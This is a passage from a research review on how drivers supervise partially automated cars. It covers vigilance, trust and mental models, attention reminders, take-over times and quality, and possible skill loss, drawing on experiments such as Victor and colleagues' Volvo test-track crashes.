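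Added up over accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane, their counts of passages are as follows.

| Driver's feeling | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Whenever drivers felt unsafe, the car had failed to do what they wanted. But the car had also failed to do what they wanted in 13 of the 54 passages about feeling safe.

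Those 13 passages contain at least two kinds of reasoning. Some drivers felt safe because they were supervising and trusted their own ability to step in. One kept a foot near the accelerator to override sudden braking, and another braked by hand when the car approached a stop sign too fast. Other drivers assumed the car had a good reason for behaviour they did not understand. One was puzzled when it moved into a lane that did not look faster, then saw the lane speed up ten seconds later. After many such cases, the driver decided it could not be coincidence. This driver may have been right about lanes, but a person who treats odd behaviour as a sign of superior judgement will find it hard to recognise an error.

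The numbers are small, and the drivers were unusual because they had joined a test programme for unfinished software and the researchers recruited them through social media. The interviews also can't show whether the car was safe when the drivers felt it was.

### Whether better knowledge changes driving

Several studies have found that drivers' understanding of their systems affects how they drive. Mason and colleagues cite a simulator experiment by Gaspar and others (2021), in which drivers who better understood adaptive cruise control reacted faster in several situations where the system did not respond. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) tested 26 people, some of whom used such a system in their own cars. When the system failed, the users' mental models affected how they reacted. The study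 found no effect of their trust in the system, but the sample was too small to rule one out. Mohammad and colleagues report that Lenneman and others (2020) found more lapses and errors on real roads among drivers who were misinformed but confident.

In other studies, learning more about the system did not clearly help drivers. Monsaingeon and colleagues had 40 people drive a simulated Level 2 car over three weeks. The automation could suspend itself in bends, fog and traffic jams, and where road markings had worn away. Some participants had a display that warned them as the system neared its limits. They came to understand those limits better, but did not necessarily drive better when the automation suspended itself. *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Boelhouwer in which an information manual did not help drivers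 make take-over decisions.

Direct reminders do not always work either. About 40% of the Autopilot and Super Cruise users in the 2022 survey said the system had at some point switched off while they were driving and would not come back on, which both systems do when drivers fail to pay attention. Yet these two groups of users were still the most comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. AAA Western and Central New York's *Trust but Verify* describes 30 drivers whose attention to driving tended to drop after weeks of using the systems. They also used the systems more when highway driving was less demanding. They seem to have learned where the automation works best and relaxed at the same time.

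Much of the difference probably depends on what the knowledge is about and what the driver lacks at the critical moment. A driver who is watching the road, sees a stopped car and wonders whether the cruise control will react can save a second or two by knowing that it won't. In Rasmussen's terms, the fact has become a rule, triggered by the sight of the stopped car. "You must supervise the system at all times" has no such trigger, because it applies equally at every moment. Knowing the system's limits also doesn't give a driver the manual skill to take a sharp bend after the steering assistance has dropped out, which was one of the tasks in the Monsaingeon experiment.

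Drivers' motivation to intervene matters too. Feng and colleagues surveyed 277 drivers in Hefei, China, and found that those who trusted automated vehicles more were less inclined to take over from them. The drivers answered hypothetical questions after watching a 28-second video, so the study only provides evidence about their intentions. Still, the finding is consistent with the idea that a driver can know she ought to intervene but see little reason to.

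A car's design may influence drivers more than their beliefs about it. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation. Some had systems that stay on when the driver adjusts the steering, and others had systems that switch off. Most owners in every group believed that theirs stayed on. But when asked about unnerving traffic situations, owners whose systems did stay on were 40% to 48% less likely than the others to say they would stay hands-off. Alexandra Mueller, the IIHS scientist who led the study, suggests that drivers become reluctant to intervene when they have to switch the system on again each time. Differences between the buyers of each brand could also explain the result.

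Some of the favourable results may have a similar weakness. Where researchers compare drivers who already know more with drivers who know less, the better-informed ones may simply be more careful. Beggiato and Krems avoided this problem by choosing which description each driver received, but their published conclusions are about beliefs, trust and acceptance, not crash avoidance.

### When an update changes the car

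Drivers learn how a system behaves with the software it has at the time, but manufacturers can now change that software overnight. Researchers have published little on how well owners' knowledge keeps up. One driver interviewed by Suryana and colleagues recalled that when automatic lane changes first came out, almost every one cut somebody off or was unsafe in some other way, but now rated the feature "just about as safe as I am".

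That judgement may have been fair, but a driver's own experience becomes a worse test of a system as the system improves. Suppose the early software made one bad lane change in 10 and an update cuts this to one in 1,000. A driver who lets the car change lanes ten times a day goes from seeing about one bad change a day to about one every hundred days. After a month without any, she can hardly tell whether the system fails once in 1,000 lane changes or never. If Beggiato and Krems's finding carries over, her memory of the old problem will also fade.

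Outdated knowledge is dangerous mainly when a system can do less than the driver remembers. If Ford changed the cruise control so that it braked for stationary cars at any speed, a driver who still believed in the 65 mph limit would merely be too careful. An update that lowered the limit to 50 mph would be far more dangerous, because she would still rely on the car to brake at 60. The drivers most at risk would be those who had learned the old limit so well that they no longer thought about it. Even an update that makes the car safer overall can shift its remaining errors to situations where experienced owners no longer watch for them.

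Changing cars has much the same effect. Of the renters in Mason and colleagues' survey who knew their car had adaptive cruise control, 78% used it, but only 19% said anyone had mentioned it when they first used the car. They presumably relied on what they had learned in another car.

A manufacturer can explain an update in release notes, but drivers would have to read them. In a survey by Mason and colleagues, 88% of respondents said they would want to learn about a car's systems when buying a new one. At the end, the survey offered them a link to about five minutes of information on these systems. Only 11% clicked on it, and 4% looked at any of the information. The researchers showed some respondents their own test score just before the link, as this might motivate them to click. Of this group, 6% clicked, compared with 14% of those who saw a neutral message.

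## Watching the system and noticing its failures

However well drivers know the system, they still have to notice when it fails and step in, which is a separate skill that ordinary driving gives them little practice in. A driver who stops paying attention while steering by hand soon feels the car wander, but a driver supervising automation gets no such prompt, because the car holds its lane whether or not she is watching. Her job has four parts: sampling the road (looking in the right places often enough), predicting what the automation will do, noticing when it does something else, and deciding to act.

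### Where each part can fail

Sampling fails when a hazard develops between looks, for example during a glance at a screen. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* uses data from 290 non-critical occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off themselves. With Autopilot on, they looked away from the road for longer at a time and made fewer driving-related glances away from the road. Similarly, in a simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), participants shifted their gaze to the speedometer about three times as often when driving manually as when using automation.

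Prediction is harder for a supervisor than for a driver. A driver knows where the car is about to go because she is steering it. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* suggests that people are less certain of the car's path under automation because they lack this knowledge. That might explain why participants looked further ahead when the automation steered, and followed each point on the road for a shorter time. A supervisor has to rely on her mental model of the system instead, so the accuracy of her predictions depends on the accuracy of that model.

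Sometimes a driver has to notice that the system has failed to act. A cruise control that has not detected a stopped car behaves as it would on an empty road, so the driver has to expect braking by a certain point and notice that it hasn't begun.

There is some evidence that drivers do this. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, mostly in North America. Part of their analysis used "looming", the closing speed divided by the remaining gap. A car closing at 10 metres per second on another car 40 metres ahead has a looming of 0.25 per second, and would hit it in four seconds if neither changed speed. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then ran it for one simulated second from the assisted car's real position and compared the simulated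 looming with the real looming. If the real looming was higher, the car was closing in faster than a typical person would have allowed.

The odds that the system would disengage in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20% for each additional 0.01 per second of this excess. The association held for takeovers timed by the driver's use of the pedals, so drivers seem to react when the car brakes less than they would. But adding this measure improved predictions of takeovers only slightly.

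Drivers often noticed problems late. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found 323 in which the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path. In 40% of those, after the driver took over, the time to collision fell below two seconds. In 97 of them, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible on the video but missing, late or wrong in the car's recorded signals. The recordings can't show which component was at fault, but the closing gap may have been the driver's only sign of trouble.

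A driver may see that the car isn't slowing but wait to see if it will, instead of deciding to intervene. The better the system usually performs, the more reasonable it feels to wait.

### Vigilance and rare failures

Research on watching for rare events began with radar in the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long its operators could search a screen for submarines before they started missing them. Norman Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step per second. Now and then it jumped a double step, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

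Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and they have two main explanations for it. One is that sustained attention is tiring, so people become worse at telling a signal from the background. The other is that people learn how rare signals are and demand stronger evidence before they respond, which can happen even to a driver who is wide awake.

Mackworth's task was duller than driving and his signal much fainter than a stopped car, so his percentages don't apply to driving. A later experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) is closer to a driver's situation. Participants did two flying tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any fault the system missed. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they caught about a third of its failures, but when it alternated between high and low, they caught about four in five. People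 who had only the gauges to watch did not show the same complacency. The participants with constant reliability had apparently moved their attention to the manual tasks, which was reasonable as long as the automation worked.

A more reliable car also makes it harder for the driver to decide when to step in, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a car usually starts to brake for slower traffic at least four seconds before it would hit it. In 50 of every 1,000 approaches it brakes later than that but still in time, and in one it never brakes. If the driver reaches the four-second mark and the car hasn't braked, waiting will work in 50 cases out of 51, or 98% of the time. In a worse car that brakes late in 50 approaches and never brakes in another 50, waiting would fail half the time, so she would brake at once. She should brake at the four-second mark in both cars, since gentle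 braking does little harm when it isn't needed, but in the better car she learns to wait because waiting nearly always works.

### Crashing with eyes on the road

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether drivers will step in when they are looking at a hazard and an instructor has told them the car won't deal with it. They recruited 106 Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve automated driving. Each supervised a Volvo XC90 for half an hour on a rural test track near Gothenburg. The car followed a robot-controlled vehicle at up to 70 km/h and drove almost faultlessly. Then the vehicle in front swerved, revealing a stationary inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead. Drivers could also have glimpsed the object from a bend several seconds earlier, before the vehicle in front hid it again.

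| Experiment | Drivers | Instruction | Reminders | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief request to supervise | None | None (the car braked) |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual on limits and duties | Eyes on road | 5 |
| 3 | 30 | Half-hour class with videos | Eyes on road | 7 |
| 3 | 30 | Half-hour class with videos | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | 9 |

In the first experiment, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once. One spent 39.6 seconds looking at the middle of the steering wheel, and another was asleep when the inflatable car appeared. Only one driver steered before the car braked automatically.

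Reminders largely solved that problem. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. But halfway through the drive the car drifted slowly into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did not stop it. Fifteen minutes later, five drove into the rubbish bag, and all five were looking at the road ahead throughout the last five seconds. One said they had almost started to steer, but "thought the car would steer away from the bag".

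The class in the third experiment covered this situation. Instructors told the drivers that the car would not detect objects on the road, and explained a scenario in which the driver has to brake or steer around an obstacle. Sixteen of the 60 still crashed, and 11 of those said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Keeping hands on the wheel did not help. Nine of the drivers who crashed were required to do so, and seven of them had been holding the wheel 15 seconds earlier. Across the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed.

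Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used videos of those 76 drivers to time when each first showed surprise, gripped the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers who crashed were generally later at every stage, and some hit the object without touching the wheel. Drivers showed surprise sooner with the inflatable car than with the bag, but they didn't steer any sooner.

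Victor and colleagues' results show that a driver who watches the road may still fail to intervene when necessary, contrary to what many discussions of partial automation assume. A camera can check where drivers are looking, but these drivers were wrong about what the car would do. They had heard the relevant fact in a class between a day and two weeks earlier, but half an hour of smooth driving seems to have outweighed it. In terms of the four parts of supervision, they sampled the road but predicted wrongly, and so decided too late.

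Drivers still need to look at the road, even though looking isn't enough to prevent every crash. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a further analysis by Tivesten and others, which found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash.

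It is unclear how much trust contributed to the crashes. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. But they gave these ratings after the event, when "I trusted the car" was also the obvious explanation for having done nothing. The setting may have raised trust too. The drivers were Volvo employees in a Volvo, with test staff in the back seat, and some said afterwards that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. The groups were also too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the class.

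Nobody in these experiments encountered the bag while driving manually, so the 28% has no manual baseline. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, does compare manual driving with supervising automation. Participants made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and with less time left before a collision, when they were supervising than when they were driving. However, there was little sign that they first looked at the hazards any later. The test-track experiments showed the same pattern, although the simulator participants had no particular reason to trust a Volvo.

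### The first weeks with a new system

Researchers at MIT and IIHS have filmed volunteers who borrowed a car with partial automation for a month and used it as their own. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that in an early trial, ten drivers of a Volvo S90 were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

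In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) applied the same analysis to 29 people in three groups. In two groups, drivers were more likely in the second fortnight than in the first to be doing something else with their eyes and hands, or to have both hands off the wheel. The third group did so at a high rate from the start. Its members were distracted for more than 30% of the time the system was on, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

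It is hard to say why the third group differed, because several things changed at once. The preprint, *Rinse and repeat* (2024), describes two software updates during the trial, one of which let the steering assistance stay on in more places. The recruitment rules had also changed. The trainers had told the first two groups about the system's limits, but they told the third about its benefits. With nine or ten drivers per group and this many differences, the trial can't show that promoting a system's benefits makes drivers careless. The 2025 paper suggests instead that the third group had spent more time on roads where the system works well.

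Relative figures such as "12 times" can also mislead. Drivers in all three groups had both hands off the wheel for less than 1% of their motorway time, including manual driving. Distraction was far more common. Drivers in the third group held a phone for 9% of their motorway time, compared with 2% or less in the other groups. The trials involved too little driving to include many crashes, so they don't show how many the extra distraction would cause.

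### Learning the reminders

Most partially automated cars try to counter this drift with attention reminders. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot inferred attention from small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it flashed a message, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

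The drivers learned this sequence quickly. Between the first and fourth weeks, first-stage messages rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while reminders that went beyond the first stage fell from 4.2 to 1.5. People were letting the message appear and then stopping it before it became unpleasant. They had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of reminders in the first week, but only 43% in the fourth. They also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended, and the share of time they spent looking off the road in the seconds around first-stage messages grew by nine percentage points.

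The reminders worked in the sense that drivers did what the car required, and lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. Mueller and colleagues take this as evidence that well-designed safeguards can shape behaviour. But these drivers had become good at predicting the reminders, which came regularly and gave immediate feedback. Mackworth's volunteers would also have done far better if the double steps had come on a schedule. Events on the road don't come regularly or give immediate feedback.

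The measure was also poor. In 52% of the first-stage cases that the researchers could code, the driver had a hand on the wheel before the message appeared but was not turning it enough for the sensor to register. On 126 occasions, drivers silenced the reminder with a knee or another part of the body. Tesla owners also complain of the opposite fault. One owner interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard to prove that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off.

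Drivers differed widely, which the averages don't show. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and 10 of the 14 drivers had none. A reminder that works for most drivers may therefore do little for the driver who needs it most.

Cameras that track the driver's gaze avoid the problem of a hand resting on the wheel, but drivers can adapt to them too. In MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026), Pnina Gershon, who worked on both month-long studies, describes "check behaviors". Drivers touch the wheel briefly, or glance at the road just long enough to avoid an alert, without returning their attention to driving. The Mach-E driver's quick looks at the windshield before the San Antonio crash would have had the same effect on the timer, whether or not he intended it.

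### Learning when to watch

Experience may also make people better supervisors. Gershon studied drivers of Cadillacs with Super Cruise and found "a high degree of collaboration between the driver and the system", she told American Press (*Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation*, 2021). She had expected drivers to switch the system on when it became available and leave it on until they left the highway. Similarly, AAA found that drivers use these systems more on undemanding roads, and AutoVision News' *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time* reports that they were less likely to switch them on in heavy traffic or bad weather.

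Drivers also seem to prepare before they take over. Wu (2026), in *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research*, describes work by Bridge Zhao and Gershon on when control passes between driver and car. They found measurable changes in the driver's behaviour, the car's motion and the surroundings several seconds before the transfer.

A finding by Wang and Zhou offers weaker support. In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started to act before the system disengaged. But the median lead was only 0.08 seconds, and the system often disengages because the driver presses the brake. The 16,446 recorded takeovers also exclude any driver who failed to notice a problem but escaped harm by luck.

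These findings show that people learn to recognise conditions in which the system often struggles. Rain and dense traffic are easy to see, and drivers meet them often enough to learn how the car handles them. The same drivers relax elsewhere, as shown by the rise in attention warnings over the six to eight weeks of the AAA study. Watching the system less on easy roads is a reasonable way to deal with common failures, but it gives no protection against a rare failure on a clear, straight, well-lit road, where the driver has no cue to look up.

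## Taking back control, and the loss of driving skill

When a Level 3 car issues a take-over request, a driver who has been reading or watching a film has a few seconds to assess the road and traffic, which a Level 2 driver should have been monitoring all along. How well she takes over depends on what she does in those seconds and on how much driving skill she still has.

### From the request to the first action

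Suppose the driver is reading on a tablet on a motorway when the car detects a stopped vehicle in its lane and sounds a chime. She has to hear the chime, recognise what it means, look up, put the tablet down, and get her hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. She also has to work out what is blocking the lane, whether the next lane is free and how fast the cars in it are approaching. Then she has to decide whether to brake or change lanes, and do it.

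These steps overlap. *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, a review of take-over experiments by McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, describes three strands that start together: physical (hands and feet), visual (looking at the road, then scanning more widely) and cognitive (understanding and choosing). Any of them can delay the others. Understanding the scene will often take longest, but a driver who is eating may know what to do before she has found somewhere to put her food. After the first action, the driver watches its effect and makes corrections.

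Returning the hands to the wheel is usually the easy part of taking back control. In an experiment by Zeeb and others, a harder secondary task did not delay this movement, but it did make drivers' take-overs worse. Detecting hands on the wheel is therefore a poor way to tell whether a driver understands the surrounding traffic.

Researchers commonly measure take-over time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10% of its travel. At that moment, the driver has only begun to respond, and the car may still be heading for the obstacle at almost full speed.

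### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average take-over times, one for each experimental condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. The slowest came from an experiment in which drivers had a 60-second countdown.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which is better evidence of cause than a comparison between experiments.

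| Condition | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of staying alert (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present (few studies) | +0.49 s |
| Looking at a task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal only (few studies) | −1.41 s |

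Drivers who are given more time to take over take longer to do so, because they can check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from earlier research on braking, between how quickly drivers can act and how quickly they are motivated to act. A take-over time of five seconds may therefore mean that the driver was slow or that she was careful, so Zhang and colleagues do not recommend that designers simply aim for the shortest possible time.

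Drivers in their own cars would probably take longer than the average of 2.72 seconds. Most of the studies tested each person in several conditions, so many participants had already practised. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. On the other hand, only five of the studies used a real car, and people in a simulator may feel less need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to decide what time budget is safe, because crashes come from the slowest responses.

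A later review of 100 papers, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, puts more weight on those slow responses. Most drivers typically take over in a fairly similar time, but a few are far slower. In one experiment without urgency, times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The review also cites 1,143 take-overs in real cars that four manufacturers had reported, with the manufacturers' averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Those drivers were probably testing the cars and expecting trouble, so their times are poor evidence of how quickly an owner absorbed in a film would respond.

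Researchers recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies that the review compares, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended budget exceeded this by about 6 seconds. Researchers evidently think that drivers need more than twice as long to deal with the hazard as to begin responding. But a very early request can look like a false alarm, so the review favours budgets that vary with the driver and the situation.

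Some cars on sale give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two real cars reached the limits of their steering and left the lane. The takeover request came about 0.56 seconds before departure in one car and 0.47 seconds in the other. Only a driver already watching the road could have prevented this.

### Why a quick take-over can be a bad one

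Take-over quality means how well the driver handles the car after taking control. Researchers measure it by how hard she brakes and steers, how steadily she keeps her lane, how close she comes to other vehicles and whether she crashes. McDonald and colleagues found that a few factors affect take-over time, including the time budget, handheld tasks and repeated exposure to take-overs. Those factors also affect quality, as do fatigue, alcohol, trust and secondary tasks that leave the hands free. A tired or drunk driver may take the wheel promptly but then drive badly.

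Time pressure makes drivers start sooner and perform worse. In an experiment by Gold and others at 120 km/h, drivers given 5 seconds to take over did so after 2.10 seconds on average, compared with 2.89 seconds for drivers given 7 seconds, but their take-overs were poorer. Li, Xuan and Li (2023), in *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, followed 40 drivers until they had passed the obstacle, returned to their lane and switched the automation back on. In more urgent situations, drivers reacted faster but took longer to complete this sequence. They also reversed the steering wheel more often while avoiding the obstacle, at an average rate of about 14 in the three more urgent situations and 9 in the least urgent. The participants were students and teachers aged 22 to 37, and the researchers deleted every run that ended in a collision, so the results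 describe only successful take-overs.

A newer meta-analysis of 51 studies supports the general pattern. Sekadakis and Yannis (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, found that shorter take-over times were associated with harsher braking and steering, more variation in lane position and moderately more crashes. Acting quickly need not be the cause, because a driver close to an obstacle has to respond fast and brake or steer hard, and is also more likely to crash.

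Sekadakis and Yannis report that drivers took over faster in heavier traffic and more slowly after urgent requests, while the 2019 analysis by Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on both. The two analyses cover different studies and may classify urgency differently, so the effect of traffic in particular remains unsettled. Both found that drivers take over more slowly when they have more time.

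On real roads, danger often peaks after the driver has taken over. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which a Level 2 car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

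That does not mean the drivers braked too weakly. Time to collision is the gap *s* divided by the closing speed *c*. If the vehicle ahead holds a constant speed, time to collision rises only when the driver's deceleration exceeds *c*²/*s*. For a car closing at 10 m/s on a vehicle 40 metres ahead, that threshold is 2.5 m/s². A driver who brakes at a steady 2 m/s² will match the other vehicle's speed with 15 metres to spare, but the time to collision falls slightly at first. A time budget therefore has to allow for the time that even an adequate response takes to have an effect.

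### Seven seconds at 120 km/h

Experimenters often use a time budget of 7 seconds. At 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second, a car covers about 233 metres in that time. Suppose the obstacle is stationary, the driver cannot change lanes, and the car holds its speed until she brakes. Hard braking on a dry road slows the car at about 8 m/s², so the stopping distance, which is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, is about 69 metres.

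If the driver brakes 3 seconds after the takeover request, she has travelled 100 metres and is 133 metres from the obstacle, so she stops about 64 metres short of it. If she brakes after 6 seconds, only 33 metres remain and she hits the obstacle at about 87 km/h. Both responses fall within the 7-second budget. Full braking prevents the crash only if it starts within about 4.9 seconds of the request, so the last two seconds of the budget are too late for a driver who can only brake.

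| Braking begins after | Distance left | Braking at 8 m/s² | Braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 167 m | Stops, 97 m to spare | Stops, 28 m to spare |
| 3 s | 133 m | Stops, 64 m to spare | Hits at 24 km/h |
| 4 s | 100 m | Stops, 31 m to spare | Hits at 64 km/h |
| 5 s | 67 m | Hits at 24 km/h | Hits at 87 km/h |
| 6 s | 33 m | Hits at 87 km/h | Hits at 105 km/h |

The right-hand column shows the effect of quality. Two drivers can both take over in 3 seconds, yet one stops well short while the other crashes. The column could describe a slippery road or a driver who hesitates to brake hard. Many drivers do brake gently. Even among the cases Wang and Zhou classed as rapid closing, only 17% of drivers braked harder than 5 m/s², although many may not have needed to.

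Körber and others tested this speed and budget in a simulator. Young drivers talking on the phone in dense traffic took 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. A driver one standard deviation slower than average would start at 4.9 seconds, the last moment for full braking. That driver could still swerve if the next lane were free, but checking takes time too. A car that slows down as it issues the request gives every driver more time to respond.

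### Which drivers crash

In *Highly automated driving*, published in December 2025, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues used a simulator to test whether a person's abilities predict how a difficult take-over will end, focusing on the choice between braking and swerving. They analysed 113 drivers aged 20 to 60. Each read a scrolling text on a side screen for about six minutes while the car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. A take-over request came at the same moment.

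Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane. The first entered the driver's blind spot three seconds after the request, so the driver had only five seconds from the end of the reading to see it and judge its speed. Fifty drivers crashed, mostly into the first car. Of the 63 who did not, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and let both cars pass, and 22 moved into the gap between them.

The participants also took nine tests of attention, coordination and thinking. The researchers compared models that predicted success from different combinations of test scores, age and driving experience. The best model used five measures. The table shows how the odds of avoiding a collision change when a driver scores one standard deviation higher on one measure and the same on the others.

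| Measure | One standard deviation | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial working memory: repeating a sequence of squares on a grid | 2 levels | +56% |
| Visuomanual coordination: keeping a cursor on a moving ball | 8.9 percentage points of the time | +42% |
| Driving experience: distance driven per year | 17,584 km | +24% |
| Inhibitory control: ignoring distracting arrows | 2.8 percentage points correct | −30% |
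| Inhibitory control: cancelling a key press already under way | 39 milliseconds faster | −34% |

Schnebelen and colleagues describe these as changes in probability, but this type of model gives changes in odds, which correspond to smaller changes in probability. Overall, 63 drivers succeeded and 50 failed, so the odds of success were 1.26 to 1, or a 56% chance. For a driver with that chance, having a working memory one standard deviation better would raise it to about 66%.

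Working memory probably helps drivers remember where several vehicles are while they look for others. Drivers who avoided a crash also placed more of the surrounding vehicles correctly on a diagram afterwards. Visuomanual coordination is part of control skill, which is the ability to guide a moving object by eye and hand.

The result for inhibitory control is surprising, because the ability to ignore distractions sounds useful. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that people with strong inhibitory control shut out the road while they were reading and were slower to let go of the text, or that they concentrated on the obstacle and disregarded the mirrors. They did not track eye movements, so they could not test either idea. (A sentence in the paper's conclusion states the relationship the wrong way round, but the results and abstract agree that better inhibitory control went with more crashes.)

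The model classified 71% of the drivers correctly, while predicting success for everyone would have been right for 56%. Even this modest advantage may be overstated, because the researchers chose the five measures from 32,767 possible combinations using the same 113 people, and such a search tends to find patterns that do not hold in a new group. They checked the chosen model by shuffling its data 10,000 times, and no shuffled version did as well, but they did not repeat the search for each shuffle. Individually, only working memory and the speed of cancelling a key press differed significantly between the groups, and neither difference would remain significant after correction for the number of tests.

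These tests are not accurate enough to decide who may drive a Level 3 car, since the model predicted success for 20 of the 50 drivers who crashed. The experiment gives better evidence that the task is hard, because 44% of regular drivers with at least two years' experience crashed when given eight seconds to take back control.

### Age and practice

Neither age nor the number of years since passing the driving test helped to predict success in that experiment. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age on takeover time across six experiments that compared age groups, some with averages as far apart as 20 and 70, even though reactions slow with age. Körber and others also found no significant difference. In another experiment, where the participants were reading and nothing was urgent, older drivers took over in 4.33 seconds and younger ones in 3.61.

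Older drivers may compensate with caution, by taking over as soon as they can, even when there is no need to hurry, and by becoming less absorbed in other tasks. These habits would keep their take-over times short even if they found taking over difficult. In one study that *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* cites, elderly participants preferred having 45 seconds to take over rather than 15. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing people over 80, so the evidence should not reassure anyone about the oldest drivers.

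Age is hard to separate from experience. Muslim, Itoh and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of gender, age, experience, and practice on driver reaction and acceptance*, put 40 people aged 22 to 69 in a simulated car that could drive itself in slow traffic. They compared four designs, which differed in whether the car or the driver changed lanes to pass a queue. Young men new to automation were slowest, taking 10.8 seconds on average to react when the car gave no advice. Older women who had used automation before were fastest, averaging 4.7 seconds when the car suggested that they take over. Each of these groups contained only five people, and they faced no imminent danger. Everyone in the older group had also held a licence for longer, so the study cannot show whether age or experience made the difference.

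Practice at take-overs has a more consistent effect on how quickly drivers take over. They are about a second faster the second time, although that alone does not show that they handle the car better. Experience of ordinary driving seems to matter more for the quality of the take-over. Schnebelen and colleagues cite two studies in which novices took over as quickly as experienced drivers but less well.

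### Whether driving skill fades

Nearly everyone in these experiments learned to drive manually and still drove that way regularly. A driver who has let the car do most of the driving for ten years may perform differently, but no published study seems to have measured the same people's manual driving before and after years of automation use.

There is more evidence about the first minutes after automation. PACTS (2023), a British transport safety charity, distinguishes these acute effects from the chronic loss of skill that might follow long-term use. In simulators, people who have just taken over drive less well, respond later and swerve more aggressively, apparently more so after a longer automated stretch. *Automation Aftereffects*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, examined this on a test track, where 17 drivers passed through the same roadworks twice by hand and twice after automation,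 once for a short time and once for a long time. Such effects may only mean that drivers' eye-hand coordination needs a moment to readjust to the car. They would occur even in an excellent driver, and they cannot show whether skill declines over years.

Reports on automation often treat long-term skill loss as a known danger. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink list deskilling among six historical pitfalls of automation, and CAR's *Impact of Automated Vehicle Technologies on Driver Skills* says that prolonged use "may cause a loss of skills". The "may" is appropriate because Bainbridge's argument makes a loss plausible but leaves open which driving skills fade, how fast, and how much practice is enough to keep them.

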